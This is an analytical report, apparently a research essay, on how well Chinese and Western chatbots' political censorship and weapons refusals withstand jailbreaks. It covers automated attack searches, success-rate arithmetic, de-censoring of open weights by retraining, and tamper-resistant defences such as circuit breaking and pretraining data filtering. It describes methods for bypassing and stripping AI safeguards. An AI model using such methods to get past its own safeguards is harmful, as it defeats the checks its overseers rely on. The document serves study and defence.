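Claude and Gemini withstood the search far better than the others in English, although both did worse in Chinese. Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen held up better in Chinese than in English, while Doubao and Kimi held up worse. A company that has to satisfy a Chinese regulator presumably cares most about how well its restrictions hold in Chinese, so the results for Doubao and Kimi suggest either that their developers did not train against such attacks in Chinese or that the training did not work.

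Hall similarly found that some models refused the original requests when he asked directly, but all the models complied once he disguised the requests. We can't tell from this how much effort a less skilled user would need.

The attack results are preliminary, partly because Liu and colleagues had not finished checking the coding. A failed search also shows only that 64 attempts were not enough, so a patient attacker could succeed more often than the search did. An ordinary user who tries twice and gives up would succeed much less often.

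### Why strict models can look fragile

Strictness and robustness were essentially unrelated across the models, but Liu and colleagues single out Claude and Gemini as the only ones that are both strict and robust. The evidence for Gemini's strictness is mixed, because it openly refused only 20.7% of the 58 repression requests in the other part of the study, which used different prompts and scoring.

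Gemini's low attack success rate may also depend partly on which requests it refuses. A lenient model may refuse only the most flagrant requests, which are perhaps the hardest to disguise. A strict model also refuses many borderline ones, and attackers can bypass those refusals more easily. Its conditional attack success rate will then be higher even if it resists disguised flagrant requests just as well.

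Suppose a developer makes a model stricter and tests both versions on the same 100 requests.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when asked plainly | 50 | 90 |
| Of those, obtained by an attack | 25 | 63 |
| Conditional attack success rate | 50% | 70% |
| Obtained with or without an attack | 75 | 73 |

The attack bypasses 25 of the original 50 refusals both before and after the model starts refusing 40 more requests. It also bypasses 38 of the 40 new refusals, because these are weak. The share of refusals bypassed therefore rises from 50% to 70%, although no request has become easier to get answered and the model withholds two more answers than before. To compare the robustness of two models fairly, researchers have to use the requests that both models refuse.

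The 40 new refusals would still be useful to a censor, because most people who run into them will not try to bypass them. Roberts describes this kind of friction, which a test of jailbreak robustness alone does not measure.

### Weapons and politics in the same model

Researchers have run more of these tests on R1 than on other Chinese models. The table compares the results. The figure for R1-0528, an updated version, is from CAISI and appears in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025).

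| Version | Requests | What the attacks achieved |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Political prompts that R1 had censored | Answers to 97.86% |
| R1 | Disguised questions on China's 31 risks | Unsafe answers to about 80–95% in most categories |
| R1-0528 | Overtly malicious requests | Responses to 94% |

R1's political restrictions look about as easy to bypass as its safety restrictions. But the figures come from different attacks, requests, scoring methods and even versions of the model, so a 10-point difference between them would not support a conclusion. The success rates are also close to the maximum, which could hide a real difference. A strong enough attack will get past both kinds of restriction nearly every time, even if one takes two attempts and the other takes 40.

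Ying and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using the same methods on political and other subjects. But under attack, V3 failed on every question about ethnic hatred and false information and did almost as badly in many other categories. These failure rates are too high to show whether one kind of refusal was stronger than another. The core-values category also includes non-political questions, so even a clear difference between categories would not isolate the effect of politics.

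The plain questions better indicate where companies have put their effort. The table gives the share of unsafe answers from five other Chinese models, excluding two kinds of risk that the researchers could not score reliably.

| Model | Core socialist values | Discrimination | Commercial violations | Other people's rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 7.9% | 26.3% | 25.6% | 15.7% |
| Hunyuan | 2.0% | 8.4% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
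| Moonshot | 2.5% | 14.3% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen-Max | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 21.8% | 36.2% | 25.6% | 22.6% |

Four of the five models did best on core socialist values, or tied for best on that and one other category. Their developers may have worked hardest on the category that worries the regulator most, or its questions may have been easier to recognise as forbidden.

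Tencent's Hunyuan was the exception. It gave unsafe answers to an average of 1.9% of disguised questions, a lower rate than for any category of plain question. A disguise should not make an unsafe answer less likely if the model understands the request. If Hunyuan refuses anything that looks like a jailbreak, that defence would protect both political and safety refusals. But a filter may have stopped the exchange, or the model may have misunderstood the question.

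CAISI's evaluations show that a model can be heavily censored and still be easy to jailbreak. NIST describes R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model and the most censored Chinese model CAISI has tested. It responded to 94% of malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

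R1-0528 scores higher than DeepSeek's other models on both jailbreak resistance and censorship, which would fit the idea that the two kinds of restriction improve together. But the censorship test only records the slant of answers to political questions, not how well that slant survives an attack. NIST also presents the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", in the Commerce Secretary's words, which gives it an interest in results that make DeepSeek look bad. Independent work does support the jailbreak finding for a later model. Struppek and colleagues easily bypassed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards, even though these had blocked every plain request.

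Among the more robust models, Claude provides the best evidence. The search by Liu and colleagues overcame only 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's refusals in English, and an earlier Claude model was among those that responded to 8% of malicious requests in CAISI's test. So a model family can hold up well on both repression and more familiar kinds of harm. But Anthropic has its own reasons to want Claude to refuse both kinds of request, and may have trained it to do so. Neither result covers requests that Claude refuses merely because they are politically sensitive, such as the Oversight Board's request for a flyer against Xi Jinping, which an older Claude model declined.

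Liu and colleagues came close to directly comparing political and non-political requests. They matched the 58 repression requests with 58 harmful requests of similar severity on topics such as hacking, harassment and chemical or biological threats. The Chinese models refused all the non-political requests when asked plainly. They then ran the search only on the political requests, so there is no attack success rate for the non-political ones.

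### A test that would settle it

Running the search on those 58 requests would show whether one model's refusals are stronger for some harms than for others, but not whether making safety refusals more robust also makes political refusals more robust, because a developer might have trained the two separately. To test this, researchers need to compare two versions of the same model that differ only in their training against jailbreaks.

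Researchers could start with an open-weight Chinese model that refuses both weapons requests and ordinary political requests. They would train one copy to refuse disguised weapons requests, using no political examples. They would train a second copy for the same amount on harmless material, to show how much any further training changes the model. Then they would attack both copies with the same budget, using only requests that both still refuse when worded plainly.

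Let W₀ and W₁ be the conditional attack success rates on weapons requests for the untreated copy (the one with harmless training) and the treated copy. Let P₀ and P₁ be the same rates for political requests. The share of the improvement that carries over is

T = (P₀ − P₁) / (W₀ − W₁)

If the training cuts successful attacks on weapons requests from 90% to 20%, and those on political requests from 90% to 60%, T is 30/70, or about 0.43. A value near 1 would mean political refusals gained as much robustness as weapons refusals, and a value near 0 would mean they gained almost none. A second experiment could involve training only on disguised political requests and measuring the effect on weapons refusals, because the effect may be stronger in one direction.

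The choice of political requests matters as much as the training. The test should use requests that the model refuses and foreign models answer, which rules out most of the collection that Liu and colleagues attacked. Naseh's filtered prompts would cover requests for information, and the citizen requests would cover help with political activity. The versions set in foreign countries would help check for over-refusal. If the treated model starts refusing to help with a petition in Canada, it has become more cautious in general, and that may explain part of its apparent robustness on Chinese politics.

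Scorers would need a list of the facts each answer should include or the tasks it should complete, since they might otherwise count R1's stock answers as successful bypasses. They would also need to accept short answers, since a sentence or two can reveal what a political restriction was meant to hide.

The test needs enough requests to measure the difference. With 50 political requests per copy, a drop from 90% to 60% would have a margin of error of about 16 points, if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples. With 400 per copy, the margin falls to about 6 points. Researchers should also record how many attempts each success took. Otherwise, if an attack eventually succeeds on every request, the results would not show a real gain in robustness, as may have happened in the tests of V3.

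The results should be reported separately for each language and each kind of disguise. If training on weapons helps a model withstand pressure but not recognise veiled references, T will be higher for attacks that state the subject openly than for those that hide it, and an average would obscure that difference.

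## Why the same robustness protects a weapons ban and a political ban differently

Even if T turned out to be exactly 1 in that test, meaning that political refusals gained as much robustness as weapons refusals, a censor and a safety engineer could benefit by very different amounts. An attack success rate measures only the share of refusals that fail. The harm also depends on how much information the user needs, how many subjects the ban covers, how persistently people try to bypass it, and whether the model openly refuses.

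### How much a user needs to get

A chatbot can break a political ban in a single sentence. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) set short rules for what a correct answer must contain. An answer about Gao Yu must state that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. An answer about *1984* must identify it as a novel and name its author. Anthropic's test for weapons answers required far more: half the technical detail that an unrestricted model would give.

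If an answer needs n details and each detail obtained by an attack is right with probability c, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability c^n.

| Chance that each detail is right | One detail | Two details | Twenty details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 36% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 0.08% |

A defence can therefore help a weapons ban even if it stops no attacks, as long as it forces attackers to use disguises that make the answers worse. The disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested did make the answers worse. In the table, lowering c from 95% to 70% almost eliminates the threat from a 20-step procedure, but a user who wants one fact about a dissident still gets it 70% of the time.

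The example exaggerates the difference somewhat. An expert can correct some mistakes, and one who knows most of a procedure may need only one missing step. Some political requests also need long, usable answers, such as a plan for a petition.

A true answer is also less useful to someone who cannot tell that it is true. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly. A user who asks three times and gets two false accounts and one true one has no obvious reason to believe the true one. A chemist, by contrast, can test a recipe, though doing so carries some danger.

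A political ban is easier to break than a weapons ban, but each leak does less harm. One person who learns why Gao Yu went to prison does the Chinese state very little harm, while one complete weapons answer could contribute to many deaths.

### How much the ban covers

Political restrictions cover far more ordinary subjects than Anthropic's chemical-weapons policy, which leaves most of chemistry unrestricted. Pan and Xu took their 145 questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. Besides Tiananmen and Xinjiang, the questions cover a boycott of *Kung Fu Panda 2*, protests over lead poisoning, a Taiwanese television company and China's laws on charity and domestic violence. They classed 30 of the questions, including the ones about those two laws, as less sensitive.

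Restrictions can also affect questions that nobody meant to be political. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suspect a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong caused the refusal. In tests described in *DeepSeek for healthcare*, DeepSeek's model gave answers that supported suppressing protests by parents after lead poisoning in Shaanxi. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes a CrowdStrike study in which DeepSeek wrote less secure code when the task involved subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive.

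A broad ban takes more robustness training than a narrow one if the model has to learn to recognise each subject in disguise. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 50,000 examples. Divided evenly, that would be 10,000 examples for each of five kinds of weapon, but only about 52 for each of the 967 political topics in a benchmark by the German company Aleph Alpha. The UK AI Security Institute reported much longer attack times for biological requests, which suggests that concentrated effort matters.

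A censor can also concentrate on a few topics. BaiChuan, the Chinese model that refused most often in Pan and Xu's tests, refused most on democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests. It seldom refused questions about leaders, policies or historical events. The other Chinese models showed a similar order. A censor may accept gaps on lower-priority topics, because an answer about the Great Leap Forward does not help anyone find out about Xinjiang. With weapons, a gap on one kind of pathogen may be enough for an attacker.

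The simplest way to enforce a broad political ban is to make a model avoid politics altogether, which can make it look safer than it is. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will assist information operations, includes 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. It attributes part of the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models to censorship rather than to recognising harm. China's standard limits this blanket avoidance by testing for over-refusal.

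### Censorship as friction

In her 2018 book *Censored*, Margaret Roberts distinguishes three ways a state controls information. Fear of punishment deters people from seeking or spreading it. Friction makes it slower, harder or more expensive to find. Flooding buries it under other material. Roberts argues that friction works because most people do not want political information badly enough to search for it. If a page will not load, they read something else. A determined minority gets through, but the state can tolerate that, and by relying on friction it avoids the resentment that harsher and more visible censorship can provoke.

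A chatbot that refuses a question about Tiananmen adds friction to finding the answer. When Pan and Xu score chatbot answers, they draw on Roberts's account of censorship and treat a completely inaccurate answer as a sign of censorship because it makes correct information harder to obtain.

Almost no chatbot users want to build a chemical weapon, but those who do may be experts and may spend weeks trying to get around a ban. A weapons ban is mainly meant to stop these people, so it fails if it stops everyone except the most determined.

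The effect of persistence is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose each attempt obtains the forbidden answer with chance p, independently of the attempts before it. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the user succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a user makes k independent attempts, each with probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds stays within 5% only if p is no higher than 1 − 0.95^(1/k). That limit is about 1.7% for a user who tries three times and about 0.005% for one who tries 1,000 times, which is some 330 times lower.

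| Success chance per attempt | User who tries 3 times | User who tries 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 27% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 3% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 10% |

When a developer lowers p from 50% to 1%, almost all the benefit goes to those trying to stop casual users, because experts still get in. When p falls further, from 1% to 0.01%, the expert's chance of success drops by about 90 percentage points and the casual user's by only 3. Early gains in robustness therefore help a censor block ordinary users, while later gains help enforce a weapons ban against determined experts.

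The final version of Anthropic's weapons classifier had one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, which is far beyond the bottom row. A censor worried only about casual users would gain almost nothing from the last few improvements.

Results from Liu and colleagues allow a rough estimate for existing models. Their search tried each request up to 64 times and overcame 74.5% of the Chinese models' refusals in English. If the attempts were independent and the requests equally hard, p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, would be about 2.1%, and someone who tried three times would succeed about 6% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.7, where the search overcame 8.3% of refusals, the same calculation gives a 0.4% chance of success within three attempts and a 74% chance within 1,000.

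By this estimate, the Chinese models look fragile to a researcher but would already stop most casual users. The 6% could be too low, because some requests are probably much easier than others and get through immediately. It could also be too high, because an ordinary user may not reword requests as well as an automated search does. Most of the requests were also for help with repression, not for information that a citizen might want.

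### When one failure predicts the next

Attempts to bypass a chatbot's censorship are not really independent of each other. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes asking DeepSeek about a lead-poisoning scandal that affected hundreds of children in July 2025. The chatbot answered that the government was protecting people's health, and it gave an equally vague or lightly reworded reply to every follow-up question. The investigation covered about 30 topics and found that changing the language did not help.

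*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports this, although its test is small. DeepSeek Chat and Kimi K2.5 scored only 1 out of 10 on questions about Taiwan in both Chinese and English. But R1's restrictions weakened considerably when Naseh and colleagues tested the model in Farsi, so switching languages sometimes helps users get around restrictions.

Correlation between attempts matters most for users who try many times. If half of all forbidden requests never succeed and the other half succeed on 3.4% of attempts, the average success rate is 1.7%, and a user who tries three times succeeds about 5% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 1,000 would almost certainly succeed, but in this example that is true for only half of the requests. An expert may do better than the formula predicts by learning from each failure and changing approach.

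The service can also limit the number of attempts. In manual tests, Pan and Xu came across censorship of whole conversations, which the service shut down and deleted, and of accounts, which a company may suspend after repeated blocked queries. If each failed attempt carries a chance s of losing the account, the user succeeds before suspension with probability

p / [ p + (1 − p)s ]

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and each failed attempt has a 20% chance of getting the account suspended, a user has a 4.8% chance of succeeding before suspension, even if they would otherwise keep trying forever. Companies that guard against weapons requests can also suspend accounts, but suspension is probably a weaker deterrent in that case, since a determined expert has more reason to open new accounts.

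### When one success is enough for everyone

The most serious objection to the friction argument is that users can share what they find. If 10,000 curious people try three times each, they make 30,000 attempts. To hold the chance of even one success to 5%, p would have to be about 0.00017%, 30 times lower than for the expert with 1,000 attempts. If one leaked answer reached everybody, a political ban would need the later gains in robustness even more than a weapons ban does.

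Foreign newspapers and encyclopedias have described the Tiananmen killings for decades, so a chatbot that describes them reveals no secret. The Chinese state is trying to keep those accounts away from people in China. A user who gets a frank paragraph from a chatbot still has to share it on platforms where censors remove such posts, so one user's success doesn't remove the obstacles for other readers.

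If an expert finds a working jailbreak after a thousand attempts, thousands of people with little skill can then use it, whether they are asking about weapons or politics. Unlike a fact, a jailbreak can stop working after it spreads. A popular one attracts attention, and Chinese providers have to retrain a model that produces illegal content, so it may not last long. Later gains in robustness still help a censor, because they make an expert less likely to find a jailbreak to share. How much they help depends on how many people would hear of the jailbreak and bother to use it before the provider blocked it.

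### Other sources and the risk of asking

Hardening one chatbot does little for a censor if users who get a refusal can switch to a more lenient one. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered with China's internet regulator, according to the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS). Some chatbots are much stricter than others. BaiChuan refused 60% of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, while ChatGLM refused 10%. More recently, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash, when asked whether China violates human rights, began its answer with "Yes" and listed the main areas. The version available to the public in China may be more guarded.

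Foreign chatbots are harder to reach from China, which began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. People who get past the block may still not find frank answers in Chinese. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) reports that the French model Mistral Medium denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang, or answered "no" when asked about them, in 69 of 70 responses in Chinese but never in French or English. This was one commentator's own test, with only ten responses in the other two languages. The problem is not limited to China. According to *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026), the *Nature* study of state media in training data also compared 37 countries and found that models portray governments with more control over the media more favourably in those countries' own languages.

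The more completely a state closes off other sources, the more it gains from making the remaining chatbots robust against jailbreaks. A robust refusal delays someone who can read foreign news by a few minutes, but it may end the search for someone who has only domestic chatbots and search engines. Refusing to give weapons information also does little when the same information is in a library textbook, so weapons bans matter most for the steps that are hard to find or to get right.

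Pan and Xu point out that the effect of a refusal also depends on who is asking. Politically informed users may ask about Tiananmen mainly to test the chatbot, and they learn little whether it refuses or answers. People who know less are looking for basic facts, so a refusal harms them more. The users most willing to try jailbreaking a political ban are therefore often those who need the answer least, whereas the people most willing to spend weeks attacking a weapons ban may be the most dangerous.

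Legal risk strengthens this pattern. A person in China who keeps rewording a forbidden question leaves a record with a company that must act against users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. Even a small chance of trouble could persuade a merely curious person to stop after one refusal. For that person k is 1, so a p of 5% is low enough to hold success to 5%. Activists may accept the risk, but the state can also use surveillance and arrest against them, so it need not rely on the chatbot's refusals.

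### Control without refusal

A chatbot can withhold information without refusing to answer, so Pan and Xu recorded the length and accuracy of answers as well as refusals. They put each of the 145 questions to nine models in 100 separate conversations, in random order. The table gives results for questions in Chinese. A range of lengths means that Pan and Xu ran the model with more than one setting for randomness. The inaccuracy rates for Ernie Bot and GPT-3.5 are calculated from the differences they report.

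| Model | Refused | Average length of other answers, in characters | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 337 | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 386–425 | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 32% | 244–251 | about 18% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 447 | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | 513–518 | about 6% |

None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the questions. The evidence on length is less clear. Excluding refusals, the Chinese models' answers are shorter on average, but much of that gap comes from GPT-4o, which wrote almost 1,000 characters per answer. One Chinese model, ChatGLM, also wrote more than GPT-4.

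Comparing each model's answer lengths across question sets is more informative than comparing the two models directly. At the same setting, DeepSeek's answers averaged 602 characters on the 30 less sensitive questions and 425 on the whole set, a drop of 29%. GPT-4's answers were about 8% shorter on the whole set. DeepSeek therefore seems to leave things out even when it answers.

DeepSeek and Ernie Bot were also much less accurate than GPT-3.5, but Pan and Xu found no statistically significant difference for BaiChuan or ChatGLM. BaiChuan's low figure of 8% may understate how often its answers were completely inaccurate. If it is a share of all responses, including refusals, then the rate among the answers BaiChuan did give was about 21%.

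In some of these answers, the models disputed the question. One Chinese model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. In others, they invented facts. A Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. This may have been an ordinary error, since the American models also gave some completely wrong answers.

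Pan and Xu do not claim to show that regulation caused the differences. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology or different customers do not fully explain it. ChatGLM, the most open of the Chinese models, came out before the 2023 Measures took effect, but it also has academic origins. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the figures are poor evidence of how Chinese chatbots behave now.

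Aleph Alpha's benchmark, published on 28 September 2026, covers newer models. The Czech news site Jarvis AI reports in *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) that Aleph Alpha put 967 hand-picked questions on politically sensitive topics to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Its grading system classed only 17% to 41% of their answers as balanced. In the rest, the models repeated the official position, avoided the question or refused. Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers 70% of the time and Mistral Small 92%.

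Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments and companies that want to avoid dependence on foreign suppliers, so it profits from results that make Chinese models look bad. Claude's 70% also shows that an answer can fail the test for reasons other than Chinese law. But the direction of the result agrees with other tests. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. In that audit, five Chinese models gave wrong or evasive answers about ten false pro-government claims 60% of the time in English and 67% in Mandarin.

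The models in Aleph Alpha's benchmark withhold information in different ways. DeepSeek V4 Pro openly refused about two-thirds of the questions. Qwen 3.6 began its answer to a question about censorship in the United States with a fairly balanced description, then ended by defending how China manages the internet. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift towards answers like Qwen's among models that read images as well as text. DeepSeek's refusals show that not every company has made that shift.

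Reframing changes the calculation about repeated attempts, because a user who does not know that the answer is false has no reason to try again. If a is the share of users who suspect that the chatbot is withholding something, the share who get the information is

a [ 1 − (1 − p)^k ]

Suppose a chatbot gives plausible answers that follow the official line, one user in ten becomes suspicious and tries to get past the restriction, and half of all attempts work. If each suspicious user tries three times, about 9% of all users succeed. A chatbot that refuses openly, so that everyone knows to try again, would have to limit the success rate to about 3% per attempt to do as well. A censor whose chatbot gives plausible answers therefore needs much less robustness.

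Pan and Xu tested models, not readers, so they did not measure a. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues from earlier research that bias in a fluent answer is harder to detect than a refusal. But many readers would recognise some official answers as propaganda. For example, *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that DeepSeek's replies about the lead-poisoning scandal included a declaration of firm faith that Party and government leadership could solve such problems.

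Developers cannot easily protect a weapons ban by having the chatbot give false answers. A false recipe might mislead a novice, but an expert could notice the error, and an innocent chemist who received it by mistake could get hurt. Weapons bans therefore depend much more than political bans on robust refusals.

Official answers can still be vulnerable to attack. R1 gave stock answers, not open refusals, to nearly all the prompts that Naseh and colleagues collected, yet their jailbreak almost always worked. R1 had kept the information, and the attack changed how the model used it. The occasional correct answers that Casademunt and colleagues got from Qwen3 models suggest that those models have also kept at least some of the information. Training a model to respond the same way however a user words a request could make stock answers more robust, just as it can refusals.

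The China Media Project, a research group, reports in Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance from them, although several of the models gave information on explosives and poisons when jailbroken. Removing a slant from every answer is harder than getting one forbidden answer, so the comparison does not establish that the political restrictions were more robust. It does show that a model's political slant can survive in products whose makers want to remove it, even when the model's weapons refusals are weak.

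## Open weights, filtered training data and service-level control

Open weights have allowed several companies to modify Chinese models and remove most of the government's official line. Even a refusal that withstands every known jailbreak gives little protection against someone who can retrain the model not to refuse.

### Chinese models without the censorship

In 2025, Perplexity published R1 1776, its retrained version of DeepSeek's R1. According to Naseh and colleagues, the company identified about 300 censored topics and trained R1 on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages.

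In October 2026, two more companies published results for modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. The privacy site anoni.net describes both in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026).

| Original model | Modified by | Test | Censored before | Censored after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Perplexity | 10,030 prompts that R1 censors | 100% | 0% |
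| Qwen3.8-27B | Interpretic AI | 113 political questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Hirundo | 500 questions written by Hirundo | 46.6% | 4.0% |

The R1 figures come from Naseh and colleagues. The other figures come from the companies that made the modified models, and anoni.net had found no independent replication by 1 November. Hirundo also counts bias and propaganda, so its percentages cover more than the others do.

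Interpretic took its questions from Pan and Xu's set and had a language model judge the answers. It does not say which model it used or whether a person checked the judgments. The company also warns that a full answer may still be wrong.

Testing a model with political questions may not reveal everything a company would want to remove. Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder write the same web service for different clients. The code had an exploitable flaw 70% of the time for a US defence contractor and 59% of the time for a Chinese one. After the modification, this gap was no longer statistically significant, but a gap between the US contractor and a neutral client remained in another comparison. Hirundo does not claim to know whether these differences were deliberate.

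A developer can also weaken censorship by accident. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 models answered questions on censored subjects more truthfully after training on ordinary chat examples. The models became less truthful when DeepSeek's model had written the answers in those examples.

Once a company has published a modified model, other people can use it without knowing how to modify one, though they need a computer that can run it or a website that runs it for them. Someone in China who uses the ordinary app still gets the original restrictions. A few downloads of a modified model matter less to a censor than to someone trying to keep weapons advice from a determined expert, so open weights probably weaken restrictions on weapons advice more than they weaken censorship.

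### Models trained on R1's answers

In distillation, developers train a model on the answers of another, usually larger, model. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into six smaller models based on Qwen and Llama. Naseh and colleagues gave these models the 10,030 prompts that R1 censors, and each model censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of them. Most of the censored prompts concerned Tiananmen.

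The test was in English, and the result may not hold in Chinese. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, gave 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese to a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Human reviewers found the Communist Party's framing in 78% of its 32 answers. But they also found it in 94% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, which belongs to the Alibaba model family that DeepSeek used as the base for the distilled model. The distilled model may have got its slant from Qwen rather than R1.

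A model easily learns censorship from training examples that contain it. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With all 30, the model censored 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, and its mathematics and science scores barely fell. In a separate comparison, ten examples with a fixed refusal led to a censorship rate of 98.5%, compared with 82% for ten of R1's stock answers.

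The model also began to censor sensitive subjects other than Taiwan, and it more often skipped its reasoning on ordinary science questions. The low rates in DeepSeek's own distilled models therefore probably mean that its 800,000 examples included very few political ones. A company that wanted its distilled models to censor could add such examples at almost no cost, although anyone with the weights could train the behaviour out again.

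### Safeguards built to survive retraining

People who want to publish a model's weights safely have the same problem with weapons refusals. A safeguard is "tamper-resistant" if it is hard to remove from the weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls reliably protecting open-weight models "an unsolved problem".

One reason is that safety training may leave the model's knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes the argument that this training often adds only a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities the model already has. Further training can then remove the wrapper without having to teach the model anything dangerous.

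A method called circuit breaking tries to disrupt the model's processing of forbidden material instead of only teaching it to refuse. Developers collect permitted texts x and forbidden texts z, then adjust the model to reduce roughly

‖a′(x) − a(x)‖ + max( 0, cos(a′(z), a(z)) )

where a stands for the original model's activations and a′ for those of the adjusted model. The first term keeps the processing of permitted text as it was. The second shrinks as the activations for forbidden text turn away from their original direction, and it reaches zero when the two are perpendicular. Developers can add latent adversarial training, in which they disturb the activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour and train the model to suppress it anyway.

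A censor could put accounts of Tiananmen in z without changing the formula. But these methods have not resisted retraining well. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred training steps or fewer, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. Using these methods to censor a model would therefore slow down a company like Perplexity only slightly.

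### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues had more success when they removed the dangerous material before training. They first searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which let more than 91% of documents through without further checks. In one version they discarded the rest, and in another a classifier decided which of those to restore during the last stage of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

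The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did poorly on questions about potentially dangerous biology but lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. They still resisted relearning the material after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of biological text, roughly the length of 2,000 novels. That is more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after training.

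Later experiments made the missing knowledge even harder to restore. Two of them removed medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other knowledge. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. For the largest, they report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine, meaning that a filtered model needs 7,000 times as much computing to reach the same level as an unfiltered one.

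Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also pushed the model away from medical text while it was learning everything else. Ordinary training changes the weights θ to reduce the loss L on a text, and their extra steps increase it:

Ordinary text: θ ← θ − η∇L
Unwanted text: θ ← θ + η∇L

Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is the step size. To bring the predictions of a model with 1 billion parameters up to an unfiltered model's level, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

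None of these models was a leading chatbot, and restoring a field of knowledge is a different task from restoring one fact. Filtering also has a weakness that more computing does not fix. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the conversation, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

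### What filtering would do to political history

A jailbreak cannot recover information that was never in a model's training data, so filtering that data could give a censor more control than the most robust refusals, including over models that people download and modify. But none of these experiments removed political or historical text, and their results for biology may not carry over.

Historical events are probably harder to remove thoroughly from training data than dangerous laboratory procedures. The details of those procedures appear mostly in technical literature, whereas people mention the Tiananmen killings in news reports, novels, biographies and arguments about other subjects, and they also use allusions that a keyword list will miss. Each passage that survives filtering also matters more, because a single sentence can be enough to state what happened, while teaching virology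 takes far more text.

A broad filter would also remove much of the text that the state wants a chatbot to learn from. The names of Chinese leaders and cities appear in much permitted text, and China's standard requires chatbots to answer questions about the country's history and political system. Removing tokens instead of whole documents would ease this problem, because a developer could delete two paragraphs on 1989 from an article about Beijing and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering can still work when some examples are mislabelled, if the developer uses enough computing power. This would help a censor whose annotators disagree about what harms the national image.

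Removing knowledge from a model also creates problems for a censor. A model that knows nothing about an event cannot defend the official account of it and may not recognise a veiled reference to it. If a user pastes in a foreign newspaper article about the event, the model may summarise it. Rathi and Radford found that developers can still align filtered models on the subject they removed, so a developer could train the model to refuse or to repeat a slogan.

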